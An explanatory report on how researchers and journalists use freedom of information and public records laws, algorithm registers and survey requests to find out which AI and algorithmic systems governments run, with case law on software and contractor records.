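# Using freedom of information and public records law to find out what AI systems governments run

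## What access laws give a right to, and what there is to find out about a government AI system

Freedom of information laws give people a right to see documents that public bodies hold. Americans usually call the state versions public records laws, and the Dutch call theirs open government law. In this report, "access law" covers them all. Researchers, journalists and campaigners have used these laws to find out what software governments run, because software now makes or prepares many official decisions about people. *Access to Algorithms* (Bloch-Wehba, 2020) lists American cities that use algorithms to detect gunshots, direct police patrols and dismiss teachers, and state agencies that use them to interpret DNA evidence and allocate Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. When the people affected ask how such a system reached its result, governments often reply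 that the method is proprietary.

### How an access law works

Almost anyone can request government records. The UK's *Freedom of Information Act 2000* lets anyone request information in writing if they give a name, an address for correspondence and a description of the information. The US federal Freedom of Information Act, whose current text is in GovInfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, opens records to any person who "reasonably describes" them. The Government of the Netherlands' *Open Government Act* (2021), or Woo, which replaced an older law, the Wob, on 1 May 2022, also lets people ask orally and does not require them to show an interest in the matter. Foreign researchers face some barriers. Regulation 1049/2001, which covers the documents of the EU's own institutions, gives the right only to EU citizens and to people and companies based in the EU, and a few American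 states, including Virginia, limit the right to their own citizens.

Public bodies have a duty to answer requests. The UK act lists these bodies in a schedule and also covers companies wholly owned by the public sector. The US federal act binds only federal agencies, but *Transparency's AI Problem*, a Knight Institute essay on AI in American government, notes that all 50 states have their own public records statutes, many modelled on the federal one. Pennsylvania's is called the Right-to-Know Law. In the Netherlands, the Woo extended the duty to both houses of parliament, the Council of State and the National Ombudsman, according to a summary by Open Overheid, the Dutch government's openness portal.

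A body that has the information must hand it over unless an exemption applies. An exemption is a ground on which the law permits secrecy, such as national security, personal privacy or a supplier's trade secrets. Some exemptions are absolute, meaning that the body can withhold any information they cover without a further test. The UK regulator's guidance, ICO's *List of exemptions*, includes court records among these. Other exemptions carry a public interest test, which requires the body to weigh the harm of disclosure against its benefit. Under the UK act, the body may withhold the information only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure, so it must disclose if the two are equal.

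The distinction can decide whether a document is released. Suppose a supplier has sent a department a report on its software's accuracy. If the supplier could successfully sue over a breach of confidence, the UK exemption is absolute. If disclosure would only hurt the supplier's sales or reveal a trade secret, the public interest test applies. Dutch law makes a similar distinction: the law firm Law & More's *Woo request in the Netherlands* gives business data supplied in confidence as an example of an absolute ground, while relative grounds have to outweigh the interest in disclosure. The EU regulation protects commercial interests unless an overriding public interest calls for disclosure. The US federal act has no general public interest test. It exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information outright, although, according to the Knight Institute essay, a 2016 amendment requires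 an agency to foresee some actual harm before it withholds a record.

A requester who is refused can appeal, usually to the same body first. In the UK, the next step is a complaint to the regulator, which has been the Information Commission since it took over the functions of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) on 30 September 2026 (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). Either side may then go to a tribunal, which can re-examine the facts. A cabinet minister can override an order against a government department by signing a certificate within 20 working days, and must lay a copy before Parliament. American requesters go to court sooner and under rules more favourable to them. The agency must justify its refusal to a federal judge, who decides the question afresh and may read the disputed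 records in private.

| Law | Deadline | Appeal route | Reach over contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Freedom of Information Act 2000 | 20 working days; longer if reasonable while the body weighs the public interest | The body itself, Information Commission, tribunal | Information that a contractor holds on the body's behalf; ministers may also designate contractors as public bodies |
| US federal act | 20 working days, plus 10 in unusual circumstances | Head of the agency, federal district court | Little, beyond records that a contractor manages for the agency |
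| US state laws | Varies; Pennsylvania: 5 business days, plus up to 30 days | Varies; Pennsylvania: Office of Open Records, then the courts | Varies; Pennsylvania: contractors' records directly related to a governmental function |
| Dutch Woo | 4 weeks, plus 2 | Objection to the body within 6 weeks, then the administrative courts | Companies working under a public body's responsibility; that body decides |
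| EU Regulation 1049/2001 | 15 working days, plus 15 in exceptional cases | Second application to the institution, then the EU's General Court or the European Ombudsman | None; only documents in the institution's possession |

Dutch requests can take longer than these figures suggest, because the time limit is suspended while the authority asks third parties for their views. Rijksoverheid's *Besluit op Woo verzoek bijverdiensten onderwijsbestuurders* (2023) records this happening to a requester who wanted to know about the outside earnings of education administrators. The authority first gave notice of the two extra weeks, then of a further wait until 28 March while the people concerned gave their views. When a request is about bought-in software, the supplier will often be a third party.

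The last column matters more for AI than for most subjects because governments buy so much of it. The Knight Institute essay cites a study that found 157 uses of AI in US federal agencies, nearly half of which came from commercial vendors or partnerships with private firms. The essay also describes how NASA received dozens of requests after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, but requesters could not get the records of United Space Alliance, the contractor with the main responsibility for the shuttle, because it was a private company.

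British law reaches further. A department in Northern Ireland had hired the company Capita to assess disability benefit claimants, and someone asked for data from Capita's audits of that work. The contract did not require Capita to supply the data routinely, but an appendix let the department make ad hoc requests for information, so the Commissioner decided that Capita held the data on the department's behalf. ICO's *Information you hold for the purposes of FOIA* (2023) describes this case and another about a London leisure centre's attendance register. In that case, a tribunal reached the same result without such a clause, because the register was connected closely enough with the council's own functions. A contract is therefore useful evidence, but not always decisive.

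### Six things to learn about one system

A welfare department might give every claim for housing benefit a fraud score from 0 to 100 and send claims above 70 to an investigator. An outsider may first want to know whether the score exists. An invoice, an internal email or an entry in an algorithm register, a public list of such systems, can prove that it does. People can then compare what the department does with what it has told parliament and claimants. The UK act gives requesters a right to be told whether a body holds the information, separate from the right to receive it, though some exemptions allow the body to refuse to confirm or deny that it does.

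Business cases, tenders and the signed contract show what the department wanted the system to do, what it paid and what the supplier promised. An outsider can use them to judge value for money, and to notice when a tool bought to rank claims for review has begun to stop payments. The contract may also determine which other records a requester can obtain, as the Capita case suggests.

Inputs are the facts that go into the score, and rules determine what happens as a result of it. A list of inputs might include the rent, the number of recent changes of address and the claimant's nationality. From that list alone, a lawyer could tell whether the department uses a characteristic protected by discrimination law, or something closely correlated with one. The rules include the threshold of 70 and the instructions to investigators, which show whether investigators are supposed to reassess the case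 themselves or simply act on the score.

The system itself consists of code, which is the program's instructions, and, if the department trained a model, weights, which are the numbers the model learned. Someone who has both can run the system. They could compare its scores for two invented claimants who differ only in nationality, or find an error that no manual mentions. Whether software and weights count as records depends on the law.

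Evaluations measure how well the score works. Suppose the department scores 100,000 claims and flags 5,000, and investigators find fraud in 1,000 of those. One flag in five was right. If a random check finds fraud in 2 claims out of 100, the score does ten times better than chance. But 2 per cent of 100,000 is 2,000 cases, so the score misses about half the fraud, and it also puts 4,000 honest people through an investigation. An outsider would want to know who those 4,000 are. If most of them come from one small group of claimants, that is a serious problem, and a report that gives only the average will not reveal it.

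Finally, records of use show how many claims the department flagged each month, how often investigators disagreed with the score, how many claimants complained and how those complaints were resolved. An evaluation may rest on old claims that the department tested before launch, while records of use show what happened afterwards, when staff were busy and the claims had changed. If investigators confirm 99 per cent of flags within two minutes, human review provides little protection, whatever the manual requires.

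Some scholars doubt that disclosure achieves much. The Knight Institute essay reports that many of them call freedom of information-style mandates naïve because the systems are too complex for the public to understand. It also quotes Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who write that "transparency alone cannot create accountable systems". This objection applies much more to a bare file of code or weights than to a contract, a list of inputs or a table of error rates. People can read those documents without special training, and they are often better to request.

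### Rules, trained models and hosted models

The department could have built its fraud score in quite different ways, and each would leave different records behind.

The agency might have written the rules by hand, such as adding 20 points for two changes of address in a year and 30 if the rent exceeds the local average by half. The source code of such a program contains the whole policy, and the specification that officials gave the programmers usually does too. Either document lets an outsider work out any claimant's score with pencil and paper. Requests for minutes and change logs can then show who chose 20 points and why.

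It might instead have trained a statistical model on past cases. A common type, logistic regression, multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds the results to a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

The code for this runs to a few lines and is much the same whatever the model predicts. The weights hold what the department learned from its data, so an outsider who obtains the code without them learns almost nothing about the policy. If the weight for a recent change of address is 0.7, a change of address roughly doubles the model's estimated odds of fraud, because e^0.7 is about 2. Larger models have too many weights to interpret this way, so one has to run them to see what they do. But training also leaves records that hand-written rules do not, such as the data set of past cases, the list of candidate inputs, the test results and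 a history of retraining. If investigators concentrated on one neighbourhood in the past cases, the model will have learned to do so too.

Or the department might send each claim to a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, on a supplier's computers. The department never has the weights of a hosted model like this. It does have the prompt (the written instructions sent with each claim), the settings, the name of the model version, the contract, any logs of inputs and outputs, and any tests it ran. The prompt is the closest thing to a rule book, but nobody can calculate from it what the model will answer, so requesters have to rely more on evaluations and logs to find out how the system behaves.

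Timing matters for all three, and probably most for the last. The UK act covers the information a body holds when the request arrives. If a department rewrote its prompt in June and kept no copy of the old one, it cannot disclose the prompt it used for decisions in May. The supplier may also have replaced the model since then.

### Request, publication and explanation

Governments also publish some of this information without a request, sometimes because the law requires it. The Department of Health (Northern Ireland) explains that every UK public body must maintain a publication scheme. The Woo requires authorities to disclose information on their policies, including implementation and evaluation, where this would not take disproportionate effort. American agencies must post staff manuals and instructions that affect the public, as well as any released record that people have requested three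 times or more. A federal manual telling investigators how to treat a fraud score would seem to fall under that duty, so it is worth checking whether it has been published before requesting it.

Rules aimed specifically at algorithms are rarer. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) examined 135 countries and found that fewer than one in five require governments to disclose their own algorithmic systems. Where publication is voluntary, the department chooses what to publish, and it may well prefer a flattering description to disappointing test results. A request lets an outsider choose what to ask for, but it covers only recorded information. If nobody wrote down why a system's threshold is 70, an access law does not oblige anyone to work out the reason.

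A right to an explanation is different, and belongs to the person a decision affects. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people subject to a fully automated decision to meaningful information about the logic involved. In the United States, courts have repeatedly held that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, requires standards that affected people can find out and challenge. Bloch-Wehba describes litigants who obtained details of automated methods through due process claims. A claimant might learn that her score was 82, mostly because of two changes of address, but not necessarily how often the score is wrong or whether it is wrong more often about people like her. According to the Knight Institute essay, a supplier can usually satisfy an individual right to an explanation without giving up its trade secrets, which may help explain why the right appeals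 to industry.

A journalist who has never claimed housing benefit has no right to such an explanation, but can ask for the error rates, the contract and the list of inputs. Bloch-Wehba considers this a main strength of access law, because it moves the work of challenging a system from the people it affects, who are often poor, to the press and the public. The journalist will not normally get the claimant's score, because exemptions for personal data protect it. The claimant has to request it herself under data protection law.

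## Finding out which systems exist

People need to know that a fraud score exists before they can request its error rates. Outsiders usually learn of a system by checking an algorithm register, if the government keeps one, or by sending a survey request. A survey request is the same question sent to many public bodies to find out which of them use a certain kind of system.

Researchers get the most from registers and survey requests by using each to check the other. They can read a register in an afternoon, but the government decides what goes in it. A survey request lets them choose the question and which bodies to ask, but takes months. Researchers who start with a register can write to the bodies that list nothing, and ask some of the others for the documents behind their entries. If they start with a survey, they can look up every system it reveals in the register and, when one is missing,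 request any record of the decision to leave it out.

The British legal charity Public Law Project built its own list. *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023) described 41 tools at launch, in areas such as policing, benefits and immigration. At the time, the official register, which publishes records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), described six. The charity's list soon grew to 55. When the official register covered only seven tools, Public Law Project pointed out in *Ministers urged to amend Data Bill and make Government AI transparent* that the Home Office and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had never submitted a record.

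*Updated PLP resource on government's use of automatic decision making* (Stuart, 2024) reports that, as of August 2024, 46 of the 55 tools in the charity PLP's figures (83.6 per cent) had been discovered or become better understood only through freedom of information requests. Because the figure combines discovery with clarification, we can't tell from it how many tools would have stayed unknown without the requests. The charity rated 38 of the 55 tools as low in transparency and only one as high.

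The official list is now longer than the charity's, which still had 55 entries in 2025 according to Public Law Project's *Public law litigation in the automated state*. But the charity's list includes police forces and local councils, which the government does not require to publish records. The gap between the lists in 2023 was good evidence that the official one left things out, but the official list's greater length now is much weaker evidence that it is complete.

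A public body can also cite a register as grounds for withholding information. In a case before the Information Commissioner's Office, the Department for Work and Pensions relied on the exemption for information a body already intends to publish, and pointed to the records it had to publish under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The exemption applies only if the body had a settled intention to publish before it received the request, so a requester can ask when it decided to publish and for evidence of that decision.

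### Survey requests since 2016

Nicholas Diakopoulos, a scholar of computational journalism, reported an early survey in 2016. He and a media law class at the University of Maryland had asked all fifty US states for documents about the algorithms they used in criminal justice, such as those used in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Nine states refused, saying that a company owned the information. Around the same time, the law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent 42 requests about a handful of named programs. Requests of this kind can show what public bodies will release about a known system, but not how many other systems exist.

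The Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University used the method in Britain. Its report *Data Scores as Governance* (2018) combined requests to public bodies with interviews and case studies to map where public services were scoring citizens. Joanna Redden, who co-wrote the report, also used requests to trace how Canadian governments adopted big data. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) reports that Redden found algorithms hard to trace because documentation was fragmented and governments published little voluntarily.

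These surveys predate generative AI and most registers, so their results don't indicate how many systems governments run today, though their method has dated less.

In the largest later survey, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, asked 27 states and the District of Columbia for their contracts with AI companies. *Here Comes the Sun(shine Week)* (Zhou, 2024) reports that two years of work produced more than 9,000 records about automated systems in public benefits programs. EPIC found 621 state contracts for AI or automated decision-making and built a database of the suppliers. Asking for contracts is practical because a procurement office can find them without deciding what counts as AI. However, the number of contracts is not the number of systems, since one contract can cover several systems and a state that writes its own software may have no contract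 for it.

EPIC also searched the contract databases that states publish, but these were poor records of which systems exist. Some entries were incomplete, and some had no documents even though similar contracts did. Several databases had no category for technology, so the relevant contracts were scattered among the others. EPIC needed the records requests partly because the published information was so hard to use.

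A request can also lead an agency to publish an overdue official list. US law requires the Department of Homeland Security to report every year on its data mining. In June 2023, EPIC requested the 2020 report and all later ones. Two months later, the department published its 2021 report, which was dated August 2022 and described a new program for vetting Afghans who had applied for special visas. Zhou infers that the department took no steps to release the report until EPIC asked.

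Chen (2025), in *AI-Driven Document Redaction in UK Public Authorities*, ran a much smaller survey of British public bodies, on software that blacks out sensitive passages before documents go to the public. In October 2024, Chen sent requests to 44 bodies (ten health trusts, ten government bodies and 24 universities) through WhatDoTheyKnow, a website that publishes both requests and replies. The five questions covered the standards staff followed, the tools they used, the details of any AI and the human review of its output, staff training, and difficulties. Thirty bodies answered, and one of them was using AI, a product called Smartbox.ai that marks personal information for an employee to check.

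Only one of the 30 bodies that replied reported using AI, but 14 others did not reply, so the true rate is uncertain. If all 14 used AI, it would be 15 out of 44, or 34 per cent; if none did, it would be 2 per cent. Nine of the ten health trusts replied, but only four of the ten government bodies did. The survey is also two years old, which is a long time for this kind of software.

Sometimes other people have already sent the requests. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, Currie and Spring collected 51 requests, dating from 2018 onwards, about DWP's systems for detecting fraud and error. The replies included 44 internal documents, which they used to reconstruct a chronology of the tools, how the department evaluated them and how they related to the work of its staff. Requesters who complained to the regulator saw more than those who accepted the department's standard refusal. It is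 therefore worth reading earlier replies before writing a new request, and treating an earlier refusal as provisional.

### How a survey goes wrong

The first difficulty is the word "AI". An official asked "Do you use AI?" may think of chatbots and answer no, even though a colleague uses a statistical model to rank claimants. Legal definitions do not resolve this. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) cites European Commission guidelines from February 2025 that count expert systems, which apply human-written rules, as AI but give linear and logistic regression as examples of systems that are not. A fraud score built with logistic regression could therefore fall outside the definition even if it was used to refer thousands of people for investigation. The Commission concedes in the guidelines that it is impossible to list exhaustively what the definition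 includes or excludes.

Requests can find more systems if they use broader terms than "AI". Public Law Project uses the term "automated decision-making", which refers to the role that different technologies play in government decisions (Leslie, *Automated state decision making*). The UK government prefers "algorithmic tool", which its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) defines as a product, application or device that supports or solves a specific problem using complex algorithms. This definition covers statistical models as well as AI, but the word "complex" still gives a public body some room to leave out a simple points system.

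Requesters can avoid most of the argument over what counts as AI by describing what the software does. They might ask for a list of any software that scores, ranks, flags or matches people or cases, or that drafts or summarises text for decisions about them, whether or not the public body calls it AI. Two or three examples, with product names if the requester has them, will help the official know where to look. If the definition is so wide that it covers every spreadsheet, the body may refuse because the search would cost too much.

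The reply "none held" is also hard to interpret, because an official who searched every department and one who looked in a single folder can both send it. Half the bodies that answered Chen gave this reply, including 13 of the 17 universities. Chen concludes that they had no formal redaction policy or procedure, which may well be right. When Chen asked about training, six bodies described some, seven said they gave none, and 17 said they held no information. Counting those 17 as further cases of "no training" would be a guess. The form of the question probably contributed to the "none held" replies, because Chen asked bodies to describe a process that they may never have written down.

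A requester can estimate how often users of a system wrongly reply "none held" by including some bodies known to use it, perhaps because a register lists it or the supplier has named them as customers. If three of ten councils named by a supplier reply that they hold nothing, the false "no" rate among known users is about 30 per cent, and negative replies from other councils deserve similar doubt. Ten is a small sample, and the real rate could be higher because councils that a supplier advertises may be more aware of their systems than most.

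Some officials give a wrong answer in good faith because they do not know what a supplier has built into its software. mySociety, the British charity that runs WhatDoTheyKnow, notes that AI often enters national and local government through systems bought from outside contractors. For example, a council might have bought a case management program in 2019, and a later update might have added a feature that uses AI to rank cases. The council's purchasing records describe a database, and its IT department has no AI project, so it replies that it uses no AI. Asking for the contract might not help, because it may be older than the feature. Requesters are more likely to find the feature by asking for the supplier's release notes, or for a list of software products that they can check against suppliers' websites.

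### What registers leave out

Most governments have no duty to publish a list of the AI systems they use. In the index by Adams and colleagues, only 18 per cent of countries required disclosure of government algorithmic systems as of September 2025, the lowest result for any policy indicator, though 58 per cent had some framework on AI transparency in general. Colombia is one of the exceptions, as a 2025 joint directive requires public bodies to publish each system's purpose, developer and data.

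Governments that keep registers decide what goes in them, and their choices can leave out the most contentious systems. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers in 2020. Peljto and colleagues cite research that found both registers covered only fairly uncontroversial municipal uses, not welfare fraud detection or predictive policing. The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems, but puts those used for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a section the public cannot see.

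**The United Kingdom.** The ATRS began in 2021 as a voluntary scheme and became mandatory for central government in February 2024. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them less than a year old, so the mandate evidently made a difference. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports 125 records by April 2026. The government had also met its promise to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every tool that departments had identified as in scope by that March. The promise did not cover tools that departments had failed to identify, or the agencies and other public bodies attached to departments.

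The mandatory scheme covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that interact with the public directly. It leaves out internal chatbots, civil servants' everyday use of Microsoft Copilot to summarise meetings, statistical models that inform general policy, and anything that has not reached the pilot stage. It also leaves out any tool whose existence the body would refuse to confirm or deny in reply to a request. This last exclusion follows the exemptions in the UK act, but the act has no equivalent of the others, so anyone can request documents about an internal chatbot even though it does not need a record in the register. For the wider public sector, Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* only recommends the standard.

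Compliance with the standard depends more on funding than on law. *Government Departments* (2026), a page on Parallel Parliament, which republishes parliamentary questions, includes a minister's explanation from February 2026 that the standard is a policy, not a statute, and that a team seeking funding for a tool in scope must first commit to publishing a record. Officials therefore have little leverage over a tool that needs no new budget, such as a feature added by an update. The minister also said that no single mandatory mechanism counts every AI tool in operation, so a requester who asks the centre of government for a complete list is likely to be told that none exists.

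The Netherlands opened its national register in December 2022. A 2024 study by Esther Nieuwenhuizen, summarised by Peljto and colleagues, found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing and that only 5 per cent of entries included an assessment of effects on fundamental rights. Oversight bodies and campaigners told her the information was of limited use. But she also found that filling in an entry made civil servants consider a system's legal basis and risks. The Dutch publication standard has no separate field for training data, so even a complete entry may not reveal which past cases a model learned from.

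**Germany.** There is no comprehensive federal register. Peljto and colleagues found at least five partial initiatives, which sometimes list the same system under different names. The closest to a register is Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten, an official platform that opened in January 2025 with 46 working systems and described 115 in May 2026. Agencies join voluntarily. The platform has fields for data protection impact assessments, but they were empty, without explanation, for every system the researchers analysed. When a field is empty, a requester can ask the agency whether it carried out the assessment, and for a copy.

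**Canada.** The federal government published its first register in November 2025, listing 409 systems. It covers only 42 of more than 200 departments and agencies. The others may use no AI or may not have reported any, so an obvious next step would be to send them a survey request. Das and colleagues studied the register and found that a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system used. Entries rarely described how staff learned to interpret a system's output, and many did not mention that the output could be wrong. The border agency's tool for flagging high-risk travellers and goods would make a good subject for a first request because it draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system listed.

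US federal agencies report their AI uses to the White House Office of Management and Budget, which publishes a combined inventory. It grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. Some of that growth reflects better reporting, and the count is unreliable. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that 15 of the 20 agency inventories it reviewed contained incomplete or inaccurate data.

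Their own study followed individual AI uses from one year to the next and found that agencies were reporting less about some of them. Agencies had classed 272 of the uses it traced as affecting people's rights or safety in 2024. A year later, 44 of these were not in the new "high-impact" category, so agencies no longer had to report impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for them. Twenty-eight went straight to "not high-impact". Agencies didn't have to justify that change, and for 18 of the 28 they gave no justification. OMB also moved ready-made commercial products into a separate file, where 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot but none had to describe what data it handled or who checked its output.

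Old releases can be more useful than the current one. In 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs listed the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, including medical conditions and laboratory results, and named race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status among the model's inputs. In 2025 it left those answers blank, with no sign that the system had changed. A requester with the 2024 file can quote that entry and ask for the current list of inputs, which is harder to deflect than a general question.

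In **Australia**, the government requires each agency to publish one statement about its use of AI, not an entry for every system. *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026) collected 101 of them. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) describes research that judged many of the statements hard to find or uninformative. Laws that let agencies automate decisions are a better starting point. Australia's information regulator started there when it reviewed 23 agencies with this authority. According to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*, public information did not identify 74 per cent of them as using automated decision-making. An agency may have this authority without using it, but a list of these laws shows a requester which agencies to ask.

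### Estimating how many systems neither list contains

A researcher who has both a register and a survey can try to estimate how many systems appear in neither. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then count how many marked fish appear in a second catch.

Suppose a register lists 40 systems and requests find 50, and 20 appear on both lists. Together the lists name 40 + 50 − 20 = 70 different systems. Of the 50 that the requests found, the register contains 20, or 40 per cent. If those 50 are a fair sample of everything the government runs, the register should contain about 40 per cent of the whole as well. Its 40 entries are 40 per cent of 100, so the estimate is

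N = 40 × 50 / 20 = 100

and 30 systems appear on neither list. Chance affects the overlap too. The usual formula for the error gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 76 to 121.

That range assumes that a system's presence on one list makes it neither more nor less likely to be on the other, which is doubtful for government software. If suppliers had built another 60 scoring features into programs that public bodies already use, and officials didn't know about them, officials would neither register them nor mention them in reply to requests. The lists would still contain 40 and 50 systems with 20 in common, and the estimate would still be 100, but the true number would be 160, and no one could detect the error from the two lists.

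Publicity has a milder effect in the same direction. Systems that have been in the news are more likely to be in the register and to come up in a survey. If this raised the overlap from 20 to 30, the estimate would fall to 67, even though the number of systems hadn't changed.

Other errors push the estimate up. Campaigners often ask about systems because the register lacks them, which might cut the overlap to 10 and double the estimate to 200. Researchers may also fail to recognise the same system under two names. Five missed matches would reduce the overlap to 15 and raise the estimate to 133. This could easily happen with the American inventories, which have no permanent identifiers. Das and colleagues had to match entries by title and description, and could not decide whether "NIH Grants Virtual Assistant" in one year was "NBS Virtual Assistant" in the next. The two lists also need the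 same definition of a system and roughly the same date, or they aren't comparable.

A third source can expose some of these problems. The best one comes from people who had no part in the register or the survey replies, such as the accounts staff who pay suppliers' invoices. If there really are 100 systems and the first two lists include 70 of them, about 70 per cent of the systems in the invoices should already be on those lists. If the invoices show 30 systems and only 10 are on the lists, the same calculation gives 70 × 30 / 10 = 210, and the researcher should abandon the figure of 100 and ask about the 20 new systems.

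## Checking that a record exists and that the government holds it

A request about a known AI system can fail before any exemption is considered, because access laws cover only certain kinds of material, and usually only if it already exists and the public body holds it. If the request fails on any of these points, the body doesn't have to weigh the public interest or show that disclosure would harm a supplier. Requesters should therefore check whether the law counts each item they want as a record, whether the body holds it or a contractor holds it on the body's behalf, and whether the body would have to create something new to answer.

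It is easy to tell whether an ordinary document exists and whether the government holds it. The US Department of Justice tells officials in training slides that 99 per cent of records will be agency records "because you have them". These questions are harder to answer for software, suppliers' files and model weights.

### Software as a record

Under some laws, requesters don't need to show that software is a record. The UK act covers information recorded in any form, which includes software. French law has listed source code among administrative documents since 2016.

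American state laws differ more in how they define a public record. Sanders, Stewart and Molchanov (2022), in *Is It Just Dumb Luck?*, compared the definitions in all 50 states and found that most resemble Florida's. The Florida Senate's *2023 Florida Statutes* (2023) list "data processing software" as a public record, along with maps, films and sound recordings. South Carolina's otherwise similar list does not mention software, so a requester there has to argue that a program falls under "other documentary materials". Alabama lists only written, typed and printed items, although its supreme court has ruled that the legislature intended a broad reading.

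Other states exclude some software outright. Arkansas excludes "software acquired by purchase, lease, or license" from public records, according to the statute on FindLaw, but not programs that state employees wrote. Alaska excludes "proprietary software programs" (FindLaw's *Alaska Statutes Title 40. Public Records and Recorders § 40.25.220*), which could be broader. Florida defines proprietary software as software protected by copyright or trade secret law, and copyright protects nearly every program from the moment someone writes it. If an Alaska court adopted that definition, the exclusion might also cover the state's own code. Neither exclusion mentions manuals, contracts, lists of inputs or error rates, so requesters in both states can still ask for those.

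The US federal act does not mention software. Congress added a definition of "record" in 1996, but it is circular because it includes any information that would be an agency record, in any format. The Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act* says that courts have decided whether software is a record according to its "particular nature and functionality", and cites two cases that reached different results.

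In *Cleary, Gottlieb, Steen & Hamilton v. DHHS* (1993), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that a government scientist's computer programs were records. Rossanne Philen had written them to analyse data from a study of L-tryptophan, a dietary supplement that health authorities had linked to a rare illness, and lawyers for the manufacturer wanted them. The government argued that a program is only a list of instructions. The judge disagreed because Philen had tailored these programs to one database, unlike a generic word processor, and they preserved knowledge about how she did the study. The judge still allowed the government to withhold the programs because they revealed the researchers' deliberations, which an exemption protects.

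In *Gilmore v. US Dept. of Energy* (1998), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that CLERVER, a video conferencing program, was not an agency record. The campaigner John Gilmore had requested the program, which a private company, Sandia, had developed while running a national laboratory for the department. The judge gave two independent reasons for the ruling. The department did not control the program, because it had only a licence to use it and could not distribute it freely. The program also revealed nothing about how the department makes decisions.

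The second reason would probably not apply to a fraud score. An earlier case involved software that the Department of Commerce had used to determine how to perform audits, and the judge distinguished CLERVER from it. A program that chooses which benefit claims to investigate is much closer to the audit software. The licence is a more serious obstacle, because most bought software comes with one.

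Both rulings come from trial courts, so other judges need not follow them, and both are more than 25 years old. Agencies have also sometimes been unsure how to handle such requests. In the Department of Energy's *Case No. VFA-0254*, an appeals official sent a request for software back to a field office because the file did not show whether the software was a record. In 2017 the media scholar Katherine Fink compared the law with US agencies' replies to requests for algorithms and found that both policy and practice were inconsistent.

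### Files that a supplier keeps

The federal act covers a record only if an agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives. The Supreme Court set this test in *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989). According to the Department of Justice guide, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, considers four factors in assessing control: whether the record's creator intended to keep control of it, whether the agency can use and dispose of it as it likes, how far agency staff have read or relied on it, and how far the agency has integrated it into its files.

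Suppose a supplier trained its fraud model on claims from 20 other authorities, then sold the finished product to the housing department. The training data, abandoned versions and engineers' notes all date from before the contract. The supplier made them for its own purposes and never sent them to the department. They fail the first step of the test because the department neither created nor obtained them.

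In the United States, an agency's right to obtain files does not by itself bring them under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), which concerned research data that a federally funded private group had produced and kept, the Supreme Court ruled that the act covers records an agency has obtained, not those it could have obtained. British law can produce the opposite result. In the Capita case, a clause that let the department call for the data was enough for the department to count as holding it.

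Congress widened the federal definition of a record in 2007 to include records that a contractor maintains for an agency, but only for the purposes of records management. This clearly covers a company that stores an agency's old files. It probably doesn't cover files that a software company keeps for its own business. FOIA Wiki's *Records Subject to FOIA* describes a case about a former Small Business Administration employee's mobile phone records, held by Verizon. The court ruled that the agency did not have to produce them because it had not extensively supervised, or become significantly entangled in, Verizon's production and management of the records. A supplier could make much the same argument about usage logs on its own servers.

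A contract can make a supplier's files subject to public records law by giving the government ownership of them. Sandia's contract did this for almost all the records Sandia generated in doing the work. The judge in *Gilmore* wrote that the records of CLERVER's development were therefore agency records, even though Sandia had them. This part of the ruling carries less weight as precedent because Gilmore seemed to have dropped his request for those records.

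Ownership can also change. Five months before Gilmore's request, the department had allowed Sandia to claim copyright in CLERVER. The judge concluded that the department had then also lost control of the technical documentation, because distributing it would infringe the copyright. Requesters should therefore ask for the original contract, its amendments, and any later intellectual property agreements.

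A delivery clause is usually better for requesters than an ownership clause. In the 1990s, the Department of Energy's regulations provided access to government-owned records held by contractors, except for commercially valuable data, which the agency would release only if the government had a copy. If the housing department's contract required the supplier to hand over the training data, test results and weights when the system went live, the department would have obtained them. The licence terms could still be an obstacle, as they were for CLERVER, unless they let the department copy and disclose what it received.

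Some laws cover contractors' records even without a contract clause. Alaska's definition includes items that a private contractor develops for a public agency, if they are preserved for their informational value or as evidence of how the agency works. Governments can also make access to records a condition of funding. In 1999 the White House Office of Management and Budget partly reversed the effect of *Forsham* by requiring grant recipients to hand over research data on request, if an agency had used the published findings in an action with the force of law.

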